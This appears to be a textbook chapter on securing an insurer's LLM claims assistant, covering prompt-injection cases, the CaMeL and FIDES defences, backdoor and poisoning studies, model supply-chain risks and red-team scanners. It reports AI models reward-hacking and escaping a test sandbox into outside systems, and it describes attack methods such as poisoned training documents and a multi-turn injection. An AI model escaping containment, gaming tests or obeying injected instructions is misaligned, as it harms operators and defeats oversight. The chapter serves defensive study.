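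In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot hide inbox data in a link, which leaked the data if the user clicked it. *Trust No AI* (2024) records that Microsoft fixed this flaw in July. About six months later, Aim Security had a similar attack on Copilot working that needed no click. These are only two cases, but they suggest that blocking individual routes for data to leak is a poor substitute for a security boundary.

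### CaMeL and what it costs

A system can use untrusted text and still keep the boundary if the part that reads the text cannot act. CaMeL, an architecture that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL has two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can return only values, such as a date or an amount. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. It checks those tags against a policy before each action.

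Suppose a handler asks such a system to pay the plumber's invoice in Mrs Khan's file. The planning model writes a program that fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the invoice also contains an instruction to e-mail the customer list to a stranger, the list is not sent, because the planning model never reads the invoice and no step in the program sends e-mail. But if the invoice contains a false account number, the program will treat it like any other value and pay into that account unless a policy on where account numbers may come from blocks the payment.

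*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, with 949 attack attempts on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attempts succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Most of the improvement came from two models. Against GPT-4.1, for example, success fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted every attempt even without CaMeL. The paper cautions against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in a large test.

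CaMeL makes agents less useful, partly because the planning model must write its program before seeing the data. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the share that agents completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Those figures exclude the effect of data policies, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on banking tasks. CaMeL also slows agents down. Li and colleagues measured a runtime overhead of 12.95 times for CaMeL and 1.63 times for ToolFence, although ToolFence is their own system and they measured only a subset of tasks.

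Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tags can miss secret information that a program reveals by leaving something unchanged. For example, if a program changes a variable only when a customer's balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret in this case because it didn't change.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical gap, which appears when agents pass work to one another, even if CaMeL protects each of them. In their example, one agent read job applications from a database, and a coordinating agent put a summary of them into its instructions to a third agent, which sent messages. An attacker's sentence in the database therefore reached the third agent as part of a trusted request. The third agent sent the summary to the intended colleague on Slack, as the user had asked, but also e-mailed it to an outside address.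 Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped all the attacks in the test but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average. An insurer that connects its claims assistant to a second assistant would have to check that connection separately.

A Microsoft team obtained similar results with a different design, FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks risky actions once untrusted data has influenced the agent. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES, after excluding cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES let 21 through. However, FIDES with its checks on completed only 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent. Many of the lost tasks required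 the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow its instructions, which is close to a claims assistant's everyday work.

These tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and stronger models lose less performance. But the tests also overstate the design's protection, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. An insurer would have to work out the right labels without knowing where the next attack will come from.

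The insurer can avoid much of this burden because its assistant does the same job every time. CaMeL and FIDES are meant for agents that receive varied requests, whereas the insurer's engineers can write the program once, by hand. A quarantined model reads the e-mail and fills in a form with the policy number, the type of damage and the amount, and ordinary code carries out the remaining steps.

The quarantined model should not also judge whether the claim is genuine. Costa and colleagues reasonably regard a yes-or-no answer as too small to carry an injected instruction, but here a single false "yes" would release £200. Planted facts are also harder to stop than planted instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks using false data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with normal security policies. They never succeeded with strict policies,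 but those are much harder to write. The code that releases a payment should therefore depend on records the sender can't edit, such as whether the policy is in force and when it last paid out.

### Limits and remaining risk for the claims assistant

The £200 limit on each payment doesn't limit the total loss. A fraudster whose e-mail tricks the assistant into paying can send it a thousand times and take £200,000. If the payment tool also stops after 50 payments a day, the assistant can't pay out more than £10,000 a day, even if every instruction it follows is hostile. Like the £200 limit, the daily cap is ordinary code that the insurer can test, whichever model the assistant runs on. The cap holds only if the counter covers every running copy of the assistant and the assistant's own account can't reset it.

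The cap limits the loss per day, but the total depends on how soon someone notices the fraud. A fraud that runs from Friday evening to Monday morning spans four calendar dates and could cost £40,000. An alert to the duty claims manager at the fortieth payment would be easy to add.

The completed threat model might contain these entries, in order of priority:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Controls outside the model | Risk that remains |
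|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile e-mail triggers payments | An e-mail address | £200 limit, 50 payments a day, payment only to the account on record | Up to £10,000 a day until someone notices |
| Hostile e-mail extracts another customer's data | An e-mail address | Access to the sender's own policy only, plain-text replies | An intruder in a customer's mailbox can see that customer's data |
| Invoice for damage that never happened | A policy and a convincing invoice | One automatic payment per policy per month, spot checks by handlers | Small frauds, as before the assistant existed |
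| Altered policy document | Staff access | A second person approves each change | Two employees acting together |
| Flood of long attachments | An e-mail address | Limits on file size and on messages per sender | Delays if many senders take part |

The cap can delay legitimate payments on busy days. If 300 customers report small leaks the morning after a storm, 250 of them will have to wait for a handler. An attacker who can't steal much could still cause similar delays by deliberately using up the day's 50 payments. The insurer should therefore set the cap a little above its normal daily volume and let a named manager raise it for a day. The finance director is best placed to sign for the remaining £10,000 because she can stop work on the payment tool. If she finds that figure too high, she can lower the cap or have the assistant draft payments for a handler to approve.

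## Protecting training data, model files and development environments

The daily cap limits what a corrupted model can cost the insurer, but it doesn't stop anyone from corrupting the model before it goes live. The case files move from the claims system to a training store, and the base model comes to the insurer from its developer, usually through a model-sharing site. Training combines the two into a new file, which an engineer tests and copies to the live server. Someone could alter or swap the material during any of these transfers, so whoever receives it has to check it before using it.

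### Data poisoning and the 250-document result

In data poisoning, an attacker places material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A poisoned claims assistant might handle ordinary claims correctly but pay any claim when an e-mail mentions a certain made-up street.

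Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They increased the amount of clean text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each made of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times,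 for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was visibly degraded at an increase of 50, and 250 poisoned documents produced an increase of more than 200 in models of every size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

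Gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more damaging behaviour. Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, when they resumed the training of an existing model. But both experiments concerned pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text. According to an appendix to the paper, the pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning.

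### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found backdoors that did survive. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

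These attacks used about half a million poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests. Making a model take a harmful action reliably therefore seems to require many more poisoned documents than making it write gibberish, at least with the methods tried so far.

The effect of poisoned data also depends heavily on how the attacker writes it. In the same experiment, the 92.7% figure came from documents that stated the trigger and its result as fact in ordinary prose, while sample conversations showing the behaviour produced 3.2%. A backdoor that disappears in one study may therefore have been poorly designed, so its disappearance is poor evidence that later training is a reliable defence.

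Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with model size. They used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a rival. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both findings could be right, because this study used smaller models and measured a general preference rather than a response to a trigger. The models in both studies were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

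Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an outsider could poison pretraining data by commenting on other people's web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is laborious by hand but feasible with a program.

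Corruption without a trigger is easier to notice than a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text in this way and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the corrupted share. A developer can see that rise in a routine quality test, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

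Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check and restrict what an agent does than to guarantee clean data. The insurer's payment tool already does this, so it would ignore a stranger's account number even if a backdoored assistant sent the request.

### Checking the 40,000 case files

The insurer has much more control over its own training cases, but having many of them doesn't protect against poisoning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that attacks using ten poisoned examples, 1% of a fine-tuning set, succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models, and that the models behaved normally on other tasks.

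Poisoned examples can also help an attacker extract training data from a model. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples kept the rate of near-verbatim extraction between about 6% and 7.5% while the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. The extracted examples were maths problems, but the insurer's cases contain addresses and bank details. The insurer should remove these details before training so that the model can't reveal them.

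Sampling is a weak defence against so few examples. A random sample of 500 cases would probably include at least one planted case if there were 200, but has only about a 12% chance of doing so if there are ten. The insurer would have to read about 8,200 cases to raise that chance to 90%.

A program can instead compare all 40,000 cases with records that claims handlers can't edit. Every claim number should exist in the claims system, and every payment described in a case should appear in the bank ledger. A case that a handler invented to train the assistant to behave badly would fail this comparison. But if the handler had actually paid an accomplice, the case would pass, and only someone who examined the claim itself might notice.

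Access control keeps the cases unchanged after the comparison. One export account writes them to the training store, the training program can only read them, and handlers have no access. The export also records a hash of the whole collection, which the training program recomputes before it starts. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can alter records of where data came from to disguise poisoned data, so the hash and these records should be stored where the person preparing the data can't change them.

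Cleaning a model after it has been poisoned may not work. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, and a later round of clean preference training disabled it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poison can survive defences applied to the data, and that mixing in clean examples weakens it only if the defender has enough trusted data. The insurer also wouldn't know the backdoor's trigger, so it would struggle to confirm that the cleaning had worked. Retraining from the untouched base model is therefore safer than cleaning the poisoned one.

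### Model files that run code

A downloaded model file can do harm before anyone sends the model a question. Many older files use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can add a call that starts a program on the machine of anyone who loads the file without restrictions. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a short description of their names and arrangement, so the file contains nothing to run. The insurer should accept weights only in formats like this.

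Model weights usually come with other files, though, and these can be malicious. In spring 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI tool on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. Its loading script installed software that steals information from Windows computers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list manipulated tokenisers and malicious adapters as supply-chain threats. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, so an altered one changes what the model receives even if the weights are genuine. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour.

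The insurer should therefore open a download on a disposable machine with no internet connection, passwords or customer data. An engineer can watch what the files do there and copy over only the ones the assistant needs. Isolation is useful even for safetensors files, because the program that reads them may have a flaw.

That program and the many libraries around it also need checking. A dependency scanner checks the exact version of each installed library against public databases of known vulnerabilities. It has to run regularly, because a library that passed one scan may later appear in a database. Pinning each library to a specific version also keeps unreviewed updates out of the build.

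### What a digital signature can prove

A hash published next to a model file reveals accidental damage, but an intruder who can replace the file on a website can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature makes the substitution much harder. The developer has a secret key and a linked public key. Signing software computes the file's hash and uses the secret key to sign it. The insurer's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hash differs and the check fails. Nobody can feasibly make a new valid signature without the secret key.

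A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the model is sound. If a developer trains on poisoned web text, as in the attack that Hu and colleagues studied, and its tests find nothing wrong, it could sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. The insurer could then verify the signature and still install the compromised model.

The check also depends on the keys. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign any file, and an insurer that took the public key from a fake download page will verify the forger's signature. Batzolis and colleagues add that no signing standard is in wide use, so many models come with no way to verify them. In that case the insurer can compare copies from two separate sources and record the hash of the one it accepts. It can then detect later changes, but it can't rule out that someone tampered with the original.

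The insurer's own signature may be more useful. After the fine-tuned model passes its tests, the head of security signs the file, and the live server loads only files she has signed. If an engineer later compresses the model to save money, the compressed version is a new file with a different hash, so it has to be tested again. The arrangement fails if the machine learning team can use her key, because they could then sign an untested file.

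### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and versions from which a system is built. For the claims assistant, the main entries might look like this in readable form:

| Component | Recorded version | Source | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Release 2.1, with hash | Developer's website | Little information about its training data |
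| Tokeniser and settings | Release 2.1, with separate hashes | Developer's website | No signature |
| Training cases | Collection of 3 March, 40,000 cases, with hash | Export from the claims system | Some cases may record real frauds |
| Libraries | Exact version of each | Public package site | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Fine-tuned model | Version 4, with signature | Insurer's own training run | Any backdoor in the base model |

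When researchers announce a flaw in a library, the insurer can use the list to find within minutes which of its systems use the affected version. The list also records past versions, so engineers can see exactly what to restore if version 5 has problems, though they also need to have kept the old files.

It is unclear how many organisations keep a bill of materials. Batzolis and colleagues give no figures, but they added it to their lifecycle as a separate stage because earlier frameworks did not clearly distinguish it, which suggests that the practice is not yet routine. A lack of formats is no longer a strong reason for not keeping one, since CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for listing software components, can also describe models and datasets.

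Batzolis and colleagues warn that these lists can be forged. A supplier could name a respectable dataset and train on a different one. A signature would show who made the claim, but not whether it was true. The insurer can check a file it has received by recomputing its hash, but it has to take the supplier's word for training data it has never seen.

A full list can reveal too much. An attacker who learns which library version the assistant uses can look up its known flaws, and a detailed account of the training data may expose business secrets. The insurer could keep the full list for its engineers and for auditors bound by confidentiality, and give customers a shorter one without exact versions.

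### Test environments and the July 2026 incidents

Verified files are of limited use if an attacker, or the model under test, can take over the machines used for training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

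The models were looking for ways to pass the test, and some of its tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating. Several safeguards that should have contained it were weak or missing.

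The test machines were isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from one another, but they shared a supporting service, and previously unknown flaws in that service allowed the isolation to be bypassed. OpenAI had also left out protections that it applies to its public products, including classifiers and automatic review of actions. In later tests, restoring ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

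OpenAI also didn't use automated monitors to read the models' written reasoning in these evaluations, though it did so in many training runs. It believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this behaviour.

An internal OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious the earlier behaviour was. They repaired the affected service and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals, though most of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations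 METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of events from 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI says it has since isolated its test machines more strongly and added network controls so that one compromised service can't open a route to the internet. It is also investing in automated tests that continually attack these barriers. It now requires the reasoning of its more capable models to be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluation. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training while it made changes, and some research work was still waiting for upgrades when it published its account in August.

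Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At both companies, the danger came from testing that reached real systems.

The claims assistant's test environment can cause losses even though the assistant is unlikely to break into anything. Testers will send the assistant thousands of hostile e-mails in the hope that some succeed, so the test copy needs a dummy payment service, invented customers and passwords that don't work on the live system. If an engineer gives the test copy a live payment password and its own daily counter, the most the insurer can lose in a day doubles to £20,000. The insurer should also list every service that the test and live systems share,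 such as the login system or the server that supplies software updates, and treat each one as a possible route between them. Alerts from the test environment should go to someone with authority to stop the test.

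## Testing a language model system for vulnerabilities

The insurer has a test copy of the claims assistant, with a dummy payment service and invented customers, and a threat model that ranks the hostile e-mail as the top threat. A vulnerability assessment can now show whether such an e-mail can make the assistant pay out money, and how often. The work starts with a written agreement, followed by automated scanning, manual red teaming and a report. Once the system has been repaired, the testers finish by repeating the attacks that succeeded.

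### Permission, access and goals

Testers need written permission, because breaking into a computer system without it is a crime in most countries. The head of security signs a page listing the machines and accounts the testers may attack, the dates, and the person who can stop the testing. An insurer that rents its model from another company should also read that company's terms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated grading, left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful text often led to account suspensions.

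The agreement also specifies what the testers are told and what they can access. To test the highest-ranked attack route in the threat model, they need only an insurance policy and an e-mail address. Letting them read the source code and system prompt as well saves days of guessing, and a determined fraudster may learn much of this information anyway. The insurer can still require that every attack in the report work from an ordinary customer's account.

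*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing goals by starting from the harm an attack could do and working back to the ways of causing it. A goal also has to be precise enough for two people to agree on whether an attempt achieved it, such as "obtain a payment without an invoice" rather than "make the assistant misbehave".

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated attack tools, defines each test by the application, its starting state, the security policy, the attacker's objective, the limits on the attacker's access, and an automatic check for success. The starting state is easy to overlook. The claims assistant makes only one automatic payment per insurance policy per month, so after one successful attack, every further attempt on that policy that month fails, however the model responds.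 Testers who don't reset the payment history between attempts will report a success rate that is far too low.

Testers should check the dummy payment ledger to decide whether an attack succeeded, since the assistant may report a payment it never made or make one without reporting it. Zhou and colleagues take their evidence from the application's records and state, which the attacker can't access. They also record failed deliveries separately, since an e-mail discarded by the spam filter doesn't test whether the assistant resists the attack.

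### Testing the model and testing the system

In the quickest test, the insurer sends text straight to the model and checks the reply. It can run thousands of these tests in an afternoon, so they are useful for choosing between two base models. But they leave out the policy search, the payment tool and the software that extracts text from attachments, so they can't show whether a hidden instruction in an invoice reaches the model or whether the payment tool pays the resulting request.

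Testing only the model can overstate some risks and miss others. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack on a model may not work against the product built on it, and that testers who ignore databases, filters and other ordinary components will miss serious weaknesses. Moia and colleagues mention a case in which problems with ChatGPT's open-source components, which no prompt to the model would have revealed, exposed users' names, e-mail addresses and payment details.

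The consequences of a jailbreak, which gets a model to break its safety rules, also depend on the system around the model. A jailbroken chatbot without tools produces objectionable text, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that in a system connected to tools, a jailbreak can become a command to read, send or execute something. The insurer should therefore use model tests to choose a model to build on, and run the tests that count towards release on the complete system.

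### How scanners make and grade attempts

A scanner is a program that sends many attacks to a model and grades the replies. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that the main tools share, in which each kind of attack has its own grader. The attacks can come from a stored list, or another model can write them during the test. The grader can be a simple rule that searches the reply for certain words, or a model with instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

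garak, a scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA, relies mainly on stored attacks. Its probes specify the prompts, and its detectors examine the replies. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probe, most with between one and five probes. According to *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, security staff with no background in machine learning can use it. It saves every reply in a file, so a tester can read the ones behind a surprising score.

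PyRIT, from Microsoft, is closer to a kit for building attacks. In its multi-step mode, one model generates a message to the target. A second model grades the reply, determining whether the attack has succeeded and, if it hasn't, whether to continue. The loop runs until the attack works or reaches a limit. Testers can edit both models' instructions to include the insurer's own goal, but they have to write those instructions well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) explains that Promptfoo, another widely used tool, runs the tests that its user lists in a configuration file.

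The claims assistant receives its input by e-mail, so somebody has to write a connector for these tools that turns each attack into a message or an attachment, delivers it and returns the assistant's reply. Without a connector, the tools scan only the model, and the insurer may mistakenly think they have scanned the whole system.

### What a comparison of scanners found

Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners against four models in 2024, using about 5,000 attack prompts. The scanners included Giskard, which tailors its tests to a description of the application, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which focuses on code. All four scanners tried jailbreaks, and each used its own grader to count how many succeeded.

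| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o's reported attack success rate ranges from 8% to 55%, depending on the scanner. The weakest model is Command R in three scanners' results and Mistral Small in PyRIT's. An attack success rate therefore means very little unless the report also names the attacks and the grader.

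Some of the disagreement between the tools comes from their attacks and some from how they grade replies. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and found that garak's grader missed up to 37% of successful attacks. PyRIT's grader was the most reliable. The mistakes were often basic. One rule counted the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the model had said it was willing to write unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. Giskard generated an unfounded requirement that the application should have a mechanism for reporting misuse, then failed a model that had properly refused to help someone hack a school's computer.

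The tool versions and models in that comparison are now two years old. Zhou and colleagues have built a benchmark that could support a newer comparison, with ten real applications, 46 attack scenarios and connectors for PyRIT, Promptfoo and two other tools. But they have so far reported only two test runs, both with Promptfoo, so the benchmark does not yet show which tool finds the most vulnerabilities.

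A newer paper, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four specialised grading models with 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. Developers had validated such graders on ordinary replies, but an attack can distort a reply so much that graders misjudge it. The result probably exaggerates the problem for everyday use, because people labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The study also concerned harmful text, which is harder to judge than whether a system made a payment. Still, a vendor's claim that its grader agrees with people 95% of the time is of little use unless the agreement was measured on replies to attacks.

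Grader error also makes comparisons between systems unreliable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which the same grader makes different mistakes on two systems. It reports a success rate of 60% for one, which is too high, and 46% for the other, which is too low. A buyer might choose the second system because of a gap created by the grader's errors.

### Microsoft's red team and what people add

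After the scan, a human red team reads the attempts that nearly worked, combines them and tries attacks that nobody has listed. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how this works at Microsoft, whose AI red team dates from 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Only 24% of the products were models, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, and the rest were applications, plugins and copilots.

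Microsoft's testers found that simple methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Many academic attacks use the model's internal mathematics to search for an effective input, which takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model. The testers more often wrote prompts by hand and combined several weaknesses. In one operation, they got a system to reveal the names of its internal functions, planted text that made it write a script using them, and ran the script to extract private data. A scanner that grades one reply at a time could easily have missed the early steps, which did no damage by themselves.

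More capable models can be easier to attack in some ways. Larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't, so they can also follow malicious instructions hidden in it. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed users' instructions better, and the report suggests that this may also make a model easier to jailbreak. An insurer that replaces its model with a stronger one can't assume that the old model's clean test results still apply.

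Microsoft's red team finds weaknesses but leaves the product teams to fix them. Microsoft's report describes automation as a way to test more widely and human judgement as essential. Its lessons come from one company's experience rather than a controlled comparison, so they don't show how many days of manual testing a small insurer should buy. The insurer could reasonably spend most of its testing budget on the two or three attack routes ranked highest in its threat model and use an automated scanner for the rest.

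Microsoft has since turned to agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. In April 2025 it published a list of the ways they fail, based partly on red teaming of its own products (*New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). The list includes agents that impersonate one another, poisoned memory and attacks that get round human approval. In June 2026, after another year of testing deployed agents, Microsoft (2026) added seven categories, partly because people had quickly taken up open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which appeared only in January. A set of test goals from 2025 will therefore have gaps, and the insurer should compare its goals with the current list before each assessment.

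### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks lets the insurer run the same tests next month and compare the results. However, it does not reproduce how a real attacker reads the system's reply and tries again.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' two test runs, Promptfoo played an ordinary member of a group on Clawith, an office platform where AI agents work for groups of employees. It had five messages to get confidential figures from a memo that only a private agent could read. The group's agent refused the first request, correctly explaining that the memo was for management only. By the fourth message, Promptfoo had learned from the refusals what the agent would accept, and it claimed to have approval. The agent accepted this without checking. After the fifth message, it got the figures from the private agent and posted them to the group.

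If the test had sent only the first message, the defence would have appeared completely successful. But adapting the messages doesn't always work. In the other run, a coding agent refused to reveal a secret key through all ten messages, even though Promptfoo used an error code from one reply to make its next request more plausible.

Two episodes can't establish how large the gap is on average. In the older scanner comparison, PyRIT's reported success rate against GPT-4o was 9% with single messages and 45% with conversations that adapted to the replies. The rate rose from 8% to 31% against Command R but fell from 30% to 19% against Mistral Small. There were only 20 conversational attacks, and the two sets of attacks were different, so these figures suggest only that the gap can be large and varies between models.

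New attacks help expose weaknesses, but they become less useful over time. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) uses a model to generate new attack cases, saves a selection as a fixed benchmark and presents it as better than three established ones at exposing weaknesses in agents built on recent models. That benchmark will have the same problem as the others once developers start training against it. The insurer needs a fixed list of attacks to detect change, and adaptive testers to find out what an attacker could do now.

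### What a success rate can show

Suppose the testers send 300 hostile e-mails and none produces a payment. If each attempt independently has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. If p were any higher, 300 failures would be less than 5% likely, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this bound.

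A 1% success rate per e-mail matters because a fraudster can send many e-mails for free. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. If p is 1%, a fraudster who sends 100 e-mails has a 63% chance of being paid at least once, and the insurer's clean test does not rule this out. To show with the same confidence that 100 e-mails have at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need about 5,800 attempts with no successes.

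The formulas depend on independence, which often fails in practice:

- **Similar attempts.** If the testers made their 300 e-mails by slightly changing ten originals, they may have learned little more than ten attempts would have told them. The upper bound for ten clean attempts is 26%.
- **Fixed responses.** A model may always accept one wording in 100 and always reject the rest. The average rate is 1%, but sending a bad wording 100 times achieves nothing, and the good one works every time.
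- **Learning.** The Clawith attacker's chances improved with each refusal, so a rate measured on first messages would have been far too low for the fifth.
- **Changes in the system.** A payment limit, a full mailbox or a remembered conversation can make one attempt affect the next.

If the testers were unimaginative, even 5,800 independent failures would show only that the assistant resists unimaginative people.

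### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

The ledger shows whether the claims assistant made a payment. Checking for other failures, such as promising a payment that the policy excludes, requires someone to read the replies. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 hostile e-mails and its grader flags 60 of them (6%) as having extracted such a promise.

Two properties of the grader determine what that figure is worth. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly calls failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship. The reported rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false alarms, which are (1 − specificity) times the share of attempts that failed. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

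true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the corrected success rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 3.4%. Of the 60 replies that the grader flagged, about 31 were real successes and 29 were false alarms. Although the grader classified 97% of failures correctly, it produced this many false alarms because failures far outnumbered successes.

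Graders can also underestimate how often a system fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. At the low failure rates an insurer hopes for, false alarms usually outnumber missed failures.

To use the formula, the insurer has to estimate both properties by having people label a sample of replies. Estimates from a small sample are very uncertain. If people label 100 failures and the grader gets three wrong, the specificity could plausibly be between about 91% and 99%. The corrected rate could then be between zero and about 6%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other figures.

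The correction becomes unstable with a poor grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of sensitivity plus specificity minus one. That quantity is zero for a grader no better than chance, which leaves the formula undefined. The paper also warns against applying an estimate of a grader's accuracy on one model to another, so the insurer should label new samples when it changes the model.

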